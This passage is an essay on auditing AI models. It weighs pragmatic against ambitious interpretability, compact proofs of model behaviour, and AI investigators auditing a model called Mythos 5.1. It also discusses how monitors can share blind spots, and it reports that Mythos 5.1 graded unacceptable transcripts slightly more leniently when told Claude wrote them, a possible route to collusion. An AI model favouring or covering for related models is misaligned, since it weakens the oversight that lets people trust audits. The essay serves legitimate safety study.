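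### How much understanding is enough?

Interpretability researchers still disagree about whether to pursue the ambitious aim of fully understanding models or to take the pragmatic approach of Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. That team tries simple methods first, on measurable tasks that stand in for safety problems.

Using this approach, the team had already reported in March 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, a much simpler tool, at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt. It then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Researchers who judged the tool only by whether its features looked meaningful might have missed this weakness.

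The weakness of the pragmatic approach is that it relies on stand-in tasks. Joshi and colleagues point out that a probe can predict a property accurately even when steering the model along the same direction does not reliably change its behaviour. Researchers therefore need a reason to expect that success on a measurable task will carry over elsewhere, and that reason will usually be a general claim about the model. A defender of the ambitious approach could add that people design such tasks around faults they have already imagined.

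Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against the ambitious approach in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They say that years of work have produced little insight into how large models behave, and that we should expect this. In their view, a large network is a complex system whose behaviour emerges from a huge number of small interactions, so any account short enough for a person to grasp will leave out much of what matters. They recommend working from the top down, studying and controlling patterns across whole layers before trying to trace neurons and circuits.

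Some evidence supports their view. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. They identified the attention heads responsible and could partly explain them, but the explanation was incomplete when they replaced the usual letters with random ones.

I think the argument works against the hope of a complete explanation in the near future but is weaker against audits. An auditor only needs to answer a few questions about the model, not compress all of it. Biologists can say which mutation causes sickle-cell disease, though they haven't compressed a cell into a page. The Mythos 5.1 audit is closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend than to what they criticize, because an NLA describes the overall state at a token rather than tracing a circuit.

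If their argument is right and behaviour emerges from a vast number of small interactions, auditing identifiable parts can't guarantee safety, because a harmful disposition might be spread too thinly for the audit to find. Barez and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to the field, also say it isn't clear that current mechanistic methods are sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

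### Proofs that cover every input

One way to deal with untested inputs is to prove something about all of them at once. Gross and colleagues did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) for small transformers that find the largest number in a list. With 64 possible numbers and four numbers per list, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists. Running the model on every list would prove its accuracy, but the number of lists grows too quickly for this to work on larger problems.

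An explanation of the model can shorten the proof. These models attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows:

1. For each pair of a larger and a smaller number, calculate how much more attention the larger one gets. With 64 numbers, there are only 2,016 pairs.
2. Use the worst case to bound how much the smaller numbers in any list can contribute to the output.
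3. Check that the largest number's own contribution exceeds this bound. Wherever it does, the model must be right.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 models trained from different seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Wu and colleagues could therefore later use such proofs to test their explanation of the networks that combine shuffles.

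*Modular addition without black-boxes* extends compact proofs to a layer of neurons, which had been a major obstacle. It treats each neuron in a Pizza network as the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. Together the rectangles approximate an integral, and mathematicians can bound the error of such an approximation without checking every input.

For larger models, the main problem is the part of the network that no explanation covers. Suppose a score includes 100 unexplained contributions of size 0.1, with random signs. They will mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 1. A proof that uses no information about their signs has to allow for a total of 10. If the right answer leads by 5, the model is almost certainly right, but the proof can't establish that. In a network with many layers, these allowances compound.

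There is also no clear statement to prove about a language model, because "harmless" has no exact definition, unlike "the largest number in a list". Someone might still prove a narrow property, such as a limit on how much a particular component can influence the output. This would help an auditor who knew which component mattered. Within its scope, such a proof needs no theory of training and no sample of other models, so it is the clearest case of knowledge about one network replacing general theory.

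### Audits by AI investigators

The other approach is to make audits easy enough to repeat. In the Mythos 5.1 pipeline, Claude already did most of the reading, and people handled the review. An automated investigator can examine far more transcripts than a person could, and developers could run it on every snapshot during training. This would largely answer the objection about new models.

Extra audits help much less if they all miss the same faults. If each audit has a 30 per cent chance of finding a fault and the audits are independent, three of them will all miss it about 34 per cent of the time (0.7³). If they share a blind spot, the chance that they all miss it could stay at 70 per cent however many audits the developer runs. Investigators built from the same family of models and equipped with the same NLA are far from independent.

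Mythos 5.1 also showed a small sign of bias when Anthropic asked it to grade transcripts that contained unacceptable behaviour. It was 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient when told that Claude had produced them. That difference would rarely change a verdict, but Anthropic treats such favouritism as a possible source of collusion. Using investigators from another developer, or giving them different tools, would be a sensible precaution.

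Automation could contribute more by producing a better estimate of s. A developer could train many models with known faults and record how often automated auditors found each kind. Human experts are too slow to run hundreds of these audits. The results would form a descriptive catalogue of faults and detection rates, which would be immediately useful in practice.

### What a doctor knows beforehand

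Medicine is a precedent for relying on the single case, though a doctor who may never need a general theory of disease still uses what people have learned from other patients to interpret one patient's results. A blood potassium of 6.5 millimoles per litre is an emergency because most people have between about 3.5 and 5, and because physiologists know that too much potassium can stop the heart. An auditor who reads "scoring-maximizing" in an NLA's description of Mythos 5.1 has no comparable normal range, apart from what earlier Claude models have shown.

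Doctors have often diagnosed and treated patients without knowing the full mechanism, though. People took aspirin for more than seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. When René Laennec introduced the stethoscope in the early nineteenth century, he worked out what the sounds meant by listening to patients' chests and, if they died, comparing what he had heard with what he found at autopsy. He could do this without a modern theory of lung disease because he had enough cases in which he could check the diagnosis.

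Models with planted faults could serve the same purpose for interpretability, with the advantage that researchers know the fault from the start. The comparison suggests that audits need a body of checked cases and some idea of which new models those cases resemble. This is much more than access to one model's weights, but less than a derivation of every circuit from training conditions.

That last requirement is easier to meet in medicine because human bodies are so alike. About one person in 10,000 has reversed internal organs, so their appendicitis hurts on the left, but doctors know about this condition and how rare it is. A model from a new family is more like a patient of another species. Paracetamol is safe for people at ordinary doses but can kill a cat, because cats' livers are poor at one of the reactions that clear it. A vet who had examined a cat thoroughly and found it healthy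 would still need to know this.
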